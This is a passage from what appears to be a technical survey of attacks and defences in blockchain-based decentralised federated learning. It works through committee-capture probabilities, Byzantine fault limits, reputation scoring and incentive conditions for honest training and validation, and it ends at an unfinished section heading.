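Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to pick i of the k seats, and each term is the chance that attackers win exactly i seats. Biscotti assumes that more than 70% of the stake is honest, so the worst case is about s = 0.3. Its experiments used three verifiers by default. With three members, the chance that attackers win exactly two seats is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and the chance that they win all three is 0.3³ = 0.027. The chance that they win at least two is therefore 21.6% per round.

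Shayan and colleagues concluded that a committee of 26 members would protect against attackers with 30% of the stake. They wanted a risk below 1% because their experiments ran for 100 rounds. But the formula gives the risk for a single round, which is about 0.94% for a committee that size. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one captured committee in 100 rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.0094)^100, or about 61%.

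To keep the risk for the whole run below 1%, the risk per round has to be about 0.01%. The smallest committee that achieves this has 74 members.

| Members | Risk in one round | Risk of at least one capture in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | almost 100% |
| 26 | 0.94% | 61% |
| 50 | 0.093% | 8.9% |
| 74 | 0.0099% | 0.98% |

A committee with an even number of members can also split evenly. An update in Biscotti needs signatures from a majority, which means 38 of 74. Attackers with 37 seats can therefore block everyone else's updates, though they cannot approve their own. An odd-sized committee avoids this problem, and the smallest odd size that keeps the risk below 1% is 79.

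The required committee size grows slowly with the length of the run. The formula gives 74 members for 100 rounds and 100 members for 1,000 rounds. The attackers' stake matters more. If it rises from 30% to 35%, the risk per round for a committee of 26 rises from 0.94% to 3.8%.

The formula overstates the risk in small networks, because it allows the same peer to fill several seats, whereas Biscotti gives each peer only one vote. Suppose there are 100 peers with equal stakes and 30 of them are attackers. The attackers would control a 26-member committee in about 0.28% of draws, and 40 members are enough to keep the risk that they control it at least once in 100 rounds below 1%. But Biscotti needs a separate committee for aggregation, and members of either committee do not train in that round. Two committees of 40 would leave only 20 peers to train.

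### What a captured committee can do

Attackers who win a majority of Biscotti's verification committee can approve poisoned updates and reject honest ones for that round. They cannot rewrite earlier blocks or publish a false total undetected, and they see only noisy versions of the updates. Capturing half of the aggregation committee is worse for privacy because it exposes individual peers' updates, and a later honest committee cannot undo that leak.

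The damage to the model may be temporary, since the next round has a new committee and honest workers can train the model back towards where it was. A backdoor may last longer, because honest data rarely contain the trigger and training on them does little to remove it. The stake attackers earn in a captured round also improves their chances in later draws.

BFLC keeps old models on its ledger, and Li and colleagues note that participants can go back to one after an attack. The participants would first have to notice the attack and agree on when it began.

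Another way to limit the damage is to make committee members justify their votes. Abed and colleagues point out that random selection does not guarantee an honest committee. In their PoCQ system, small committees publish every vote with the measurements behind it, and any peer can recompute most of the result. This exposes a validator that invents measurements to get a rival's update rejected, even if its whole committee colludes. It does not help when the measurements are correct but fail to detect a poisoned update.

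### One half or one third?

In the calculations above, attackers need a majority of the committee. Other designs fail once attackers hold one third, because those designs have no trusted party to count the votes.

Suppose a committee of nine has seven honest members and two attackers. Four honest members want to accept an update and three want to reject it. If a server counts the votes, each attacker votes once and everyone gets the same result. Without a server, members send their votes to one another, and the attackers can send different votes to different members. They send accept votes to the four who want to accept, who then count six votes to accept. They send reject votes to the three who want to reject, who then count five votes to reject. Both groups believe they have a majority, and they may continue with different models.

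Requiring seven votes prevents this. Any two groups of seven out of nine share at least five members, and only two members are attackers. At least three honest members would have to vote both ways, which they don't do.

Suppose up to f of n members are dishonest. Honest members cannot wait for more than n − f votes, because the dishonest ones may never reply. Any two groups of n − f members have at least n − 2f members in common. That overlap must contain an honest member, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must be greater than 3f. Practical Byzantine fault tolerance (PBFT), a widely used agreement protocol, has this limit.

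In *Holdout SGD* (Azulay, Globerson and colleagues, 2020), randomly chosen workers propose updates and a randomly chosen committee tests them on private data. The design tolerates almost half of the workers being Byzantine if an honest server coordinates the vote. Without the server, the limit falls to one third, because the workers must agree among themselves on the random number that selects the committees and on the resulting model.

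Both limits can apply within one system. BFLC's median scores are safe while attackers hold fewer than half the committee seats, but Li and colleagues ran it on a ledger that uses PBFT, which works only while fewer than a third of the machines maintaining the ledger are faulty or malicious. In BDFL, which Zhang, Hua and Qian (2023) present in *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain*, peers combine models themselves and can ask a group of auditors to check a neighbour's model. At least two thirds of the auditors must sign each result, and Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers control no more than a third of them.

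A random committee must be much larger if its protocol tolerates only one third of its members being malicious, rather than one half. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) gives committee sizes for a network where 25% of the nodes are malicious. To keep the risk of a bad committee below about one in a million, the committee needs more than 600 members at the one-third limit, compared with 80 at the one-half limit.

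At 30%, the attackers' expected share of the committee is close to one third, and an unlucky draw can easily push it higher. Nine dishonest members are enough to break PBFT in a committee of 26, and the chance of drawing at least nine is about 37% by Biscotti's formula. Keeping the risk below 1% over 100 rounds would take more than 2,600 members.

Committees of that size are impractical with PBFT. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Venugopal and Buyya, 2025) explains that the communication PBFT requires grows with the square of the number of nodes. Going from 26 members to 74 multiplies it by about eight, and going from 26 to 2,600 multiplies it by 10,000.

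### Choosing the members

A random draw that gives every participant the same chance is hard to manipulate if nobody can predict it. It also brings varied data onto the committee over time. But it is open to Sybil attacks, so it needs some control over who joins. In Holdout SGD's serverless version, each worker runs the lottery using its own secret key, so attackers do not know in advance which workers to knock offline.

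Election by score makes attackers do useful work before they can get a seat. Li and colleagues therefore consider it more secure than a random draw, but acknowledge that it can leave some participants' data unrepresented. A hospital with unusual patients may score badly with the current members and never get a seat. Without it, the next committee is more likely to undervalue similar data.

The scores also have to be true. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) considers a client that exaggerates its model's accuracy to become the leader, then replaces the shared model's parameters with random numbers. The paper proposes a zero-knowledge proof of the claimed accuracy. This rules out false claims, but an attacker can still become leader with a good model and misbehave afterwards, so others have to check the leader's work too.

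Stake-weighted election removes the advantage of false names. Biscotti assigns each peer a section of a ring in proportion to its stake, then uses the hash of the latest block to pick points on the ring, so nobody can work out the result before that block exists. But stake may have little to do with good judgement. Rangwala and colleagues warn that participants with large stakes and poor data could dominate, which is a particular problem if stake is money rather than credit for past work.

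Yang (2022), in *Decentralized Federated Learning Based on Committees and Blockchain*, describes how an attacker could exploit deposits. It opens many accounts, puts down large deposits, wins control of the committee and later takes its money back. Yang's answer is to rank candidates by a mixture of deposit and accuracy:

weight = p × deposit + (1 − p) × accuracy × average deposit

The average is taken over the deposits of the leading candidates, and p sets how much a candidate's own deposit counts. Suppose p is 0.3, and attackers fill all the leading places with deposits of D each. If their models are 60% accurate, each has a weight of 0.3D + 0.42D = 0.72D. An honest candidate with a deposit of 5 and an accuracy of 90% has a weight of 1.5 + 0.63D, so the attackers win if D is more than about 17. If their models were only 40% accurate, their weight would be 0.58D and no deposit would be large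 enough. Rich attackers can therefore still win with mediocre models, though not with bad ones. Yang also notes that a system is easiest to take over early on, when it has few participants, and has the founders agree on the initial members beforehand.

### Splitting up the checking in DICE

In the designs above, each committee member typically checks every update, so each member's work grows with the number of workers. *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking into small pieces. It is designed for adapting an existing model to a new task. A requester, such as a medical institution, supplies the model and pays workers to train it on their private data. Validators check and combine the updates.

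A worker or validator may not have enough memory for a large model, so the requester selects a slice of the model's layers for each worker to train and compresses the remaining layers into a small substitute. Validators can test slices in a similar way. An update passes if it performs well enough on the requester's validation data and does not look like a copy of earlier work.

The checking forms a tree. Each leaf is the task of verifying one worker's update, and each task above the leaves combines the results of two tasks below it. The task at the top, called the root, produces the combined update. Four workers need four verifications and three combinations, and 64 workers need 64 and 63, for a total of 127 tasks. (If the requester has to split the model for the validators, there is a tree for each part.)

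Validators choose tasks at random and first submit a fingerprint of each result, so that others cannot copy it. Honest validators all run the same calculation on the same inputs and should get identical fingerprints. DICE then handles each task in one of three ways:

- If all the submitted fingerprints for an ordinary task match, DICE accepts the result without a vote.
- If two fingerprints differ, DICE cancels the result and any results further up the tree that depend on it. It then draws a committee, weighted by stake, to vote on the disputed task. Members must redo all the tasks beneath it before their votes count, unless they have already done them.
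- The root always gets a committee vote, even if nobody disputes it. Otherwise attackers could quickly forge a final result without doing any of the work.

Colluding validators could try to be the only ones to check a task, so that nobody disputes their false result. Once enough validators have done their share, DICE therefore assigns each of them another random set of undisputed tasks to check. They can reuse results they have already submitted.

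A small quota of tasks reduces the work per validator but requires many more validators. The paper recommends a quota equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of workers, which is 6 tasks for 64 workers. DICE aims for less than a one-in-a-trillion chance that an undisputed task escapes every honest validator. With these settings and a single tree, its formulas require at least 1,713 validators, of whom 1,428 must complete their quotas. A higher quota would reduce these numbers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and let the requester adjust it.

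DICE also assumes that honest validators hold more than two thirds of the stake, although a decision needs only a little over half of the committee's expected votes. The margin allows for unlucky draws. Even with it, the one-in-a-trillion target requires committees with about 1,360 votes on average, and a validator can hold several of them.

Validators earn more for completing more tasks correctly. This could tempt a slow validator to submit a wrong result on purpose, because the dispute would give it time to complete more tasks. DICE therefore destroys part of the stake of any validator whose result differs from the final one for the same inputs:

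penalty = base penalty + (tasks affected by disputes / all tasks) × validators' total reward for the round

Suppose the total reward is 1,000, the base penalty is 10, and the dispute is over a combination of four updates. The dispute affects seven of the 127 tasks, so about 55 of the reward depends on work done after it began. The penalty is about 65, so even a validator that collected the whole 55 would lose money overall. The calculation does not include gains from outside the system, such as a competitor's payment for slowing down the training. It also depends on honest machines producing exactly the same output, which is why DICE prescribes uniform rules for calculating and encoding results.

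The requester keeps much of the server's role. It chooses the slices, compresses the model and sets the initial pass mark. If repeated votes fail to settle a dispute, it decides whether to restart. Most importantly, it supplies the validation data. A correct vote in DICE shows that validators applied the requester's test as instructed, but not that the test was good. Lin and colleagues assume that the requester won't cheat because it wants a good model, which is reasonable when the requester is the main user. Workers who also depend on the model would have to trust the requester's choice of data.

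### Votes inferred from gossip

Peers that exchange models directly have no common aggregator, but they may still want to agree on which models are eligible for averaging. *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) presents gspDAG-FL, a system that uses a record of the exchanges to reach this agreement. It builds on an existing method called Hashgraph.

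Each participant passes models to its neighbours in a series of short steps. At every step, it signs a small record that includes a fingerprint of its previous record. When a participant accepts a model, it and the sender both sign for the transfer. Some participants, called full nodes, collect these records and use them to reconstruct a graph of who passed which model to whom. They do not need the models themselves.

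Full nodes work out the participants' votes on the models by applying a fixed rule to the graph, so participants never send explicit votes. Once a participant's history connects it to the starting points of more than two thirds of all participants, the rule counts the participant as voting for every model in that history. Later records that connect to enough of these votes can confirm a model. Full nodes with the same records always reach the same answer, and they exchange short signed statements to settle which models they have confirmed.

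The default simulation has 15 participants, six of them full nodes. A model needs 11 of the inferred votes and then confirmation from five full nodes. The system assumes that at most four participants are Byzantine, including no more than one full node.

Confirmation establishes where a model came from and that its maker did not send out conflicting versions, but not that the model is safe. Each participant judges safety itself by testing the confirmed models it has received on private examples and dropping any whose outputs differ too much from those of its own previous model. The examples contain no triggers, so a backdoor could go undetected. Participants then average the models they have kept, and their results may differ.

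The full nodes don't judge the quality of models, but they are still a committee, and their number limits how many attackers the system can survive. The system can't tolerate two or more Byzantine full nodes, but if four of the 15 participants were Byzantine and the six full nodes were chosen at random, that would happen about 54% of the time. Taherpour and Wang assume that the number of Byzantine full nodes stays within the limit. In their smallest simulated network, with five participants and two full nodes, they ensured this by choosing the full nodes only from non-Byzantine participants.

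## How do reputation scores work, and when do they fail?

A committee that judges each update in isolation treats a participant with a hundred good rounds the same as one whose update it just rejected. A reputation score carries each participant's history into the next round. This makes repeated attacks harder, but participants can build up a score, fake one or abandon one.

### What a score decides and where it comes from

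A system can use reputation to select workers, weight their updates, weight their votes or set their pay. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single score for the first three. When a participant picks workers for a round, reputation makes up 30% of each candidate's rating, and hardware, spare capacity and network delay make up the rest. The system then averages the workers' updates, weighting each by the worker's number of examples multiplied by its reputation. A new shared model needs approval from voters who hold 67% of the total reputation, and a change to the protocol needs 90%. Gauntlet, a system for training language models on an open network, uses each peer's rating to help set its pay.

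A reputation score can draw on the rater's own experience, other people's opinions or both. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) uses both. Each organisation that wants a model keeps an opinion of every worker it has hired. These opinions use subjective logic, which separates belief, distrust and uncertainty, and so distinguishes having no experience of a worker from having mixed experience. A worker earns a negative mark if its update fails a poisoning test, or if it finishes too quickly for the amount of data it claims to have. The organisation combines its own opinion with those that others have stored on a permissioned ledger, and hires workers above a threshold. It still aggregates the updates itself, and the paper assumes that it does so honestly, so the design decentralises only the record of past judgements. *MURIM* (2025) also uses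 subjective logic, in its case to set rewards, and also relies on a central server.

A reputation score can be no more reliable than the test it is based on. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) measured how often several detectors caught a backdoor attack and simulated the resulting scores. In one non-IID experiment, Multi-Krum caught 96% of malicious updates, and the attackers' average score fell to 0.09. An accuracy-based method caught 49%, and the attackers' average score was 0.42. A third method caught none, and their average was 0.76.

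### The Beta model

OpenCLAW-Nexus keeps two running totals for each participant, α for good rounds and β for bad ones. Both start at 1. After each round the system updates them and computes the reputation r:

α ← 0.95α + o

β ← 0.95β + (1 − o)

r = α / (α + β)

Here o is 1 for a good round and 0 for a bad one. At least three evaluators decide which it was by adding the participant's update to the model, testing the result on separate parts of a public dataset and taking a majority vote. The factor of 0.95 reduces the weight of old evidence over time. Without it, r would be the standard estimate of a success rate based on the Beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about such rates.

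A newcomer starts at 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and one good round raises its score to 1.95 / 2.90, or about 0.67. After 50 good rounds, α is 18.54 and β is 0.08, so r is about 0.996. The table shows how the score then falls if the participant attacks in every round and the evaluators catch every attack, and how it would fall with a factor of 0.8 instead.

| Detected bad rounds | r with a factor of 0.95 | r with a factor of 0.8 |
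|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.943 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.107 |
| 13 | 0.493 | 0.055 |

The score r falls below 0.5 after 13 detected bad rounds and below 0.3 after 23, at which point the participant loses its vote. A longer clean record would hardly help the attacker. With 500 good rounds beforehand instead of 50, r would fall below 0.5 after 14 bad rounds instead of 13, because the totals hold only about 20 rounds' worth of evidence.

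Forgetting faster, with a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.95, cuts the 13 rounds to four, but an attacker that stops attacking can also recover its score in four. Faster forgetting also makes honest participants' scores less stable. If evaluators wrongly reject an honest worker's update in one round out of four, its score averages 0.75 with either factor. The score typically strays about 0.07 from that average with a factor of 0.95 and about 0.14 with 0.8, so with 0.8 a run of wrong rejections is much more likely to push the worker below a threshold. A factor of 0.8 would also prevent anyone from qualifying for sensitive operations in OpenCLAW-Nexus. The system requires α + β to be at least 10 for these operations, as a sign that it has enough evidence about the participant, and with a factor of 0.8 the sum never exceeds 5.

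These figures count only detected attacks. An undetected attack counts as a good round and raises the score. Over many rounds, r approaches the share of rounds the evaluators judged good, whatever the participant actually did.

In the procedure Jia and colleagues describe, reputation scores change only after voters have accepted the round's model. An attack crude enough to get the whole model rejected would therefore not lower the attacker's score.

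### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

A majority vote corrects individual errors only if the evaluators don't all make them together. Jia and colleagues consider three evaluators who are each wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³, or about 6.1%. If they are always wrong on the same occasions, the majority is wrong 15% of the time, the same as a single evaluator.

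Real evaluators fall somewhere in between, because they may run the same software, stumble over the same kind of example or collude. Jia and colleagues describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. For m evaluators with an error rate of η, they give an upper limit on the majority's error:

η + ρ · η(1 − η) · (m − 1) / m

They estimate ρ at 0.22 in their own network, which gives a limit of 16.9%. This is cautious, since a single evaluator errs only 15% of the time. A simple model gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost to correlated errors. Suppose that in 22% of cases all three evaluators share one judgement, right or wrong, and in the rest they err independently. The majority is then wrong 8.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% if the evaluators always erred independently. In this model, adding more evaluators cannot bring the error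 below 0.22 × 15%, or 3.3%.

Such errors pull everyone's score towards the middle. At an error rate of 16.9%, a participant whose updates are always good would settle at about 0.83, and one whose updates are always bad at about 0.17. Jia and colleagues try to reduce the correlation by drawing evaluators from different regions and rotating the test examples. Attackers can also capture a panel of three easily, as the same arithmetic used for committees shows. If 20% of the candidates are attackers, they will hold a majority on about one panel in ten.

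### Rewards as stake in VBFL

In the Beta model, reputation fades. *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (Chen, Asif and colleagues, 2021) instead describes VBFL, a system in which participants accumulate rewards that count as stake. In each round, the system randomly makes every device a worker, validator or miner. Validators vote on the workers' models. Each miner collects the votes into a candidate block, and the block of the miner with the highest stake wins. All devices then average the models that have at least as many positive as negative votes in that block.

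In the final version of Chen and colleagues' method, a validator trains the shared model on its own data for one epoch (one pass through the data), then compares the worker's model with the result. It gives the worker a negative vote if the worker's model scores more than 8 percentage points lower on the validator's test examples. Chen and colleagues first had validators compare the worker's model with the previous shared model, expecting only malicious models to be much less accurate, but accuracy also dropped steeply when an honest device began training the shared model on its own data. They chose the 8-point limit from the logs of an experiment in which they knew who was malicious, which real validators could not do. In their tests, every device also had the same full set of test examples, so validators did not have to judge models against unrepresentative data.

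In VBFL, a worker whose update is accepted earns one unit of reward per training example per epoch. A validator earns one unit for each signature it checks and another for each vote, and a miner earns one for each signature it checks. The tests used 12 workers, five validators and three miners, and each device held 3,000 examples and trained for five epochs. One accepted update was worth 15,000 units, compared with 24 for a validator's work in a round and 60 for a miner's. Stake is therefore almost entirely a record of accepted training, weighted by the amount of data. Workers report that amount themselves, so overstating it would raise a worker's stake, just as it raises a worker's weight in federated averaging.

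### Evidence that others can recheck in PoCQ

Nobody can recheck the private tests behind VBFL's rewards. In PoCQ, Abed and colleagues base reputation on published measurements instead. A round works like this:

1. Each worker trains the model and publishes a fingerprint of its update, along with the size of the change to each of the model's layers.
2. After the ledger has closed the block with these commitments, the worker sends the update itself to four to six validators. The previous block determines who they are, so nobody can choose their own judge.
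3. Each validator compares the update with the others it holds. It votes against the update if at least two of the four layer sizes are more than 2.5 times the median or less than a tenth of it. It also votes against an update that clearly points the opposite way from the rest.
4. The validator publishes its vote with the measurements behind it.
5. The network removes any validator whose vote contradicts the published evidence. It weights the remaining votes by reputation and accepts updates that receive more than half of the weight.
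6. A lottery, in which each participant's chance is proportional to its reputation, picks the leader who writes the next block.

Workers commit to their updates before seeing anyone else's, so they cannot tailor an attack to the honest updates of the same round. Checking each update's fingerprint against those already on the ledger also catches free-riders that resubmit an old update or copy a neighbour's exactly. The check misses slightly altered copies, because their fingerprints are different.

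Anyone can recompute the size test, but recomputing the direction test requires the updates themselves. PoCQ therefore lets a worker whose update was rejected demand that the validator reveal the updates it used for comparison. The peers who sent those updates then lose some privacy.

In PoCQ, a participant's reputation starts at 0.5 and stays there for the first five rounds. After that, the system multiplies it by 0.9 each round and adds 0.1 if the participant's update was accepted or subtracts 0.1 if it was rejected, keeping the result between 0 and 1. A participant whose reputation falls below 0.1 is suspended for five rounds and then returns at 0.5. Each further suspension lasts twice as long as the previous one. Three rejections in a row are enough to suspend a newcomer, whose reputation falls from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.215 and then 0.094. A participant with a perfect score is suspended after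 six.

### Discarding a bad identity

The 13 bad rounds in the Beta example are also about how long a participant can misbehave before it would do better to abandon its identity and register again. A newcomer starts at 0.5, so registering again improves any score below that.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in communities where people can easily take new names. They found that members can still cooperate well if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members, and proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better. Suspicion of newcomers is therefore a disadvantage of letting people change their names freely.

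OpenCLAW-Nexus bars new identities from coordinating the aggregation, and from votes that need a high quorum, for 100 cycles. Without the voting restriction, if 1,000 honest participants had a reputation of 0.85 each, about 840 newcomers at 0.5 would hold a third of the total and could block decisions. But newcomers can still train, so a saboteur could register a new identity for every attack and submit each poisoned update at a reputation of 0.5. The update would then carry more than half the weight of one from an established worker with the same amount of data. PoCQ's permanent removals also work only if a removed participant cannot register a new key.

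### Newcomers shut out and early leaders entrenched

If every participant starts with a reputation of zero, one that discards its identity has to build its reputation again from nothing. *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, 2025) applies this rule in a system where peers exchange models directly. Each peer ranks the others by how reliably they have sent models when asked, how often their models passed its filter and how greedily they make requests. It asks the highest-ranked peers for models and sends its own to the highest-ranked of those who ask.

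The ranking multiplies a peer's other scores by its reliability, so a peer that has never sent a model gets zero however good its data are. This does no harm if everyone joins at the same time, but a latecomer ranks last both when others decide whom to ask for a model and when they decide whose requests to serve. It can improve its rank only by sending a requested model, and in a busy network nobody may request one.

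A rule meant to keep out fake newcomers can also protect incumbents indefinitely. Participants in OpenCLAW-Nexus keep lists of contacts, and when a list is full, a newcomer can replace an established contact only if its reputation is at least 0.15 higher. Scores cannot exceed 1, so no newcomer can replace a contact whose score is above 0.85, and Jia and colleagues report that honest participants end up above that level. Workers seem to have been chosen for training more evenly. In the paper's 100-round accounts of privacy loss, the busiest device trained in 56 rounds, compared with an average of 50.

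In VBFL, an early lead can last as long as the system runs. Stake never decays, so a device that joins late and performs as well as the others will always have less. Reassigning roles each round limits this advantage because the device with the most stake is only sometimes a miner, but whenever it is, its block wins. PoCQ instead chooses a leader by lottery. Three candidates with scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 would each have about a one-in-three chance of leading, whereas VBFL's rule would always pick the first. PoCQ also caps reputation at 1, so latecomers can catch up.

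### Building trust to spend it later

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that an attacker may behave well to gain trust and then attack. Jia and colleagues call this "reputation farming" and acknowledge that their analysis does not cover it. Under the Beta model, an attacker that poisons every fifth update and is caught each time will settle at a score between 0.78 and 0.82. This is well above the threshold of 0.3, so the attacker can continue indefinitely.

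A common defence is to make reputation slow to gain and quick to lose. In the BDFL system of Zhang and colleagues, auditors halve a participant's reputation after a bad update, while a good update adds only 0.01 for each standard deviation by which its accuracy exceeds the recent average. In their simulation, an attacker that struck in rounds 4, 10, 50, 80 and 90 was expelled only after round 95. Under the Beta model, the same attacker would still have had a score of 0.91 after its last strike. But halving can hurt honest participants. If auditors wrongly flag one with a score of 0.8, its score drops to 0.4, and it would need 20 rounds with accuracy two standard deviations above the recent average to recover.

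Slow averaging also limits how much reputation attackers can recover. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes attackers who regained some reputation by pausing to submit honest updates, but the recovery was small because the formula gave 90% of the weight to the past.

Attackers who wait before attacking can also harm honest workers. Bouchiha and Blanc found that the Multi-Krum filter's false alarm rate rose from 7% to 26% when a backdoor attack began in round 60 instead of at the start. They suggest that the attackers had time to blend in. The filter's fixed quota may explain much of the increase. In these tests it dropped seven of 20 updates every round, whether or not anyone was attacking, and the six attackers filled most of that quota only once they became active. A reputation system built on this filter would lower honest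 workers' scores before the attack began.

### Mutual praise

When a reputation score depends on peers' opinions, attackers can rate each other highly and everyone else poorly. *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning* (von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which peers rate one another by the similarity of their models and pool the ratings on a ledger. In a test with poisoned models, the malicious peers rated each other higher than the honest peers rated each other, and they could do this without lying because their models really were alike.

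Deliberate lies could do more harm, by giving attackers almost the same scores as honest peers. Suppose six honest peers rate each other 0.8 and rate four attackers 0.1, while the attackers rate each other 1 and the honest peers 0. An attacker's average rating is then (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.1) / 9 = 0.40, and an honest peer's is (5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0) / 9 = 0.44. von der Assen and colleagues cut scores that are far from the median, but only when the scores are widely spread, which these are not. Their own test of false ratings used random numbers, which the system caught. Taking the median of the ratings, as BFLC does, would restore the difference as long as most raters are honest. In this example, attackers would score 0.1 and honest peers 0.8.

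Jia and colleagues lower the reputation of pairs of evaluators whose votes match suspiciously often. But honest evaluators also vote alike when they judge the same updates correctly. The test has a 1% threshold for chance matches, so applying it to all of the roughly 500,000 pairs among 1,000 participants would flag about 5,000 pairs even if all the votes were independent.

Herath and colleagues avoid the problem by having no shared score. Each peer relies on its own experience, so praise from others has no effect. But a peer gets no warning from others either, and an attacker that has lost one peer's trust can start again with another.

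In PoCQ, attackers cannot arrange to judge each other, and anyone can expose a false result in the size test. The direction test is weaker against false approvals than against false rejections, because only a worker whose update was rejected may challenge a vote. If colluding validators happen to hold most of the reputation on an accomplice's panel, they can report a false direction to get a bad update accepted, and nobody has the right to make them prove the result.

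### Honest participants with unusual data

Non-IID data are hard for any filter, so a specialist hospital may send good updates that regularly fail a similarity test. Reputation turns those separate rejections into a lasting disadvantage. If the test accepts 55% of the hospital's updates, the hospital's score in the Beta model will average 0.55, and its accepted updates will count for little more than half as much as those of a hospital with a perfect record. In PoCQ, which subtracts from the score for each rejection, the same hospital's score would tend towards 0.1, the level at which suspensions begin.

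Bouchiha and Blanc explicitly base reputation on agreement with the consensus. Their system first blends each update with its nearest neighbours, increasingly favouring those with high reputations. Blending reduced false alarms in their tests and may help a hospital whose data are only slightly unusual. But if a hospital's data are very different from the rest, each rejection reduces its influence on the consensus used to judge its next update.

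OpenCLAW-Nexus keeps separate scores for different kinds of task, so a participant's weak results in language processing do not affect its score in image recognition. Separate scores do not help a hospital whose patients are unusual within a single task. PoCQ addresses this by making suspensions temporary, and in its tests it excluded far fewer honest participants than VBFL did.

Even a temporary suspension can increase the remaining attackers' share of active participants. In one test with 20 participants, Abed and colleagues combined six lying validators with four attackers whose poisoned updates stayed within the normal range. PoCQ removed all six liars but also suspended four honest participants. As a result, the four poisoners' share of active participants rose from a fifth to two fifths.

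## When does it pay to train and validate honestly?

A suspension or a lower score deters a rational participant only if it costs more than doing the work. That depends on the size of the reward, the cost of the work and how often the validators' tests give wrong results. Many designs leave this calculation out. *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* (2022) reviewed 40 designs that combined a blockchain with rewards, and found that only 12 analysed the incentives theoretically.

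### The worker's choice

Suppose a worker earns a reward R for an accepted update, pays c to train it and puts down a deposit S. If validators reject the update, the worker gets no reward and loses the deposit. They reject a free-rider's update with probability p and an honest worker's, by mistake, with probability q. The expected profits are:

honest work: R − c − q(R + S)

free-riding: R − p(R + S)

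Honest work pays at least as well as free-riding if

(p − q)(R + S) ≥ c

A worker can also stay away and earn nothing, so honest workers take part only if

R − c ≥ q(R + S)

The table uses a reward of 10 and a training cost of 4.

| Deposit S | False-alarm rate q | Detection rate p needed | Honest worker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1 |
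| 90 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −1 |

The deposit cuts the required detection rate from 40% to 4%, because a rejected worker loses 100 instead of 10. Validators with a reliable test could then check a small random sample of updates. But an honest worker who is wrongly rejected also loses ten times as much. At a false-alarm rate of 7%, honest workers lose money on average and leave.

Validators wrongly reject updates from some honest participants more often than from others. Suppose they wrongly reject 2% of updates from ordinary hospitals and 10% from a specialist hospital with unusual patients. With a deposit of 90, an ordinary hospital makes 4 per round and the specialist loses 4. With no deposit, the specialist would make 5. A large deposit can therefore drive out honest participants with unusual data while working well for everyone else.

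Sometimes no deposit works. If the test rejects 30% of free-riders' updates and 20% of the specialist's honest ones, the deposit must be at least 30 to make free-riding unattractive, but the specialist leaves if it is above 20. Both conditions can hold only if

R ≥ c · p / (p − q)

which means a reward of at least 12 in this case. As p and q get closer together, the necessary reward grows without limit, so money cannot make up for a test that barely distinguishes free-riders from honest outliers.

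These formulas assume that workers care only about their average profit. A small clinic might reasonably refuse a 5% risk of losing 90 in return for an average gain of 1. The formulas also leave out gains from outside the system.

### Why validators stop checking

Validators also face the verifier's dilemma, in which the better a system deters cheating, the less reason they have to check for it. If a check costs 1 and a validator earns 50 for catching a bad update, checking pays only when more than one update in 50 is bad. Once cheating is rarer than that, a rational validator approves every update without checking, and cheating becomes safe again.

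*opML* (2024), a proposal for checking machine-learning calculations on a blockchain, works out the rates at which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

cheating rate = k / (v + l)

checking rate = (b + k) / (b + S)

Here k is the cost of running the calculation, v is the validator's reward for catching a cheat, and l is the validator's loss if cheating goes unnoticed. A submitter who cheats gains b if nobody checks and loses the deposit S if somebody does. With k = 1, v = 40, l = 10, b = 9 and S = 91, submitters cheat 2% of the time and validators check 10% of the time. Raising the deposit to 191 halves the checking rate to 5% but leaves cheating at 2%, because validators respond to the stronger deterrent by checking less. In this model, a larger deposit reduces cheating only if some of it goes to the validator who catches the cheat.

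Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, proved that no payment rule can make honesty stable for both trainers and validators if validators report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes and checking has a cost. When all the work is honest, a validator can report "success" without checking and receive the same pay, so it earns more by skipping the check.

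Another approach is to let anyone challenge a validator's report. In the training system that Li and Dahmani (2023), in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, propose, validators report truthfully if

d · φ · S ≥ B + cost saved by not checking

where d is the probability that somebody successfully challenges a false report, φ is the share of the deposit that the validator then loses, and B is the most it could gain from outside. With a 10% chance of a challenge, half the deposit at risk, a saving of 4 and no outside gain, the deposit must be at least 80. The condition has no term for false alarms because the scoring rule is assumed to give every honest validator exactly the same result.

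Somebody still has to recheck the reports, so the dilemma moves from the validators to the challengers who check them. Li and Dahmani typically give a successful challenger half of the forfeited amount, or 20 in this example. Their condition for challengers compares this reward with the cost of checking a report that is wrong, but challengers do not know in advance which reports are wrong. If rechecking costs 4, it covers its cost only when at least one report in five is false.

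### Planting errors for validators to find

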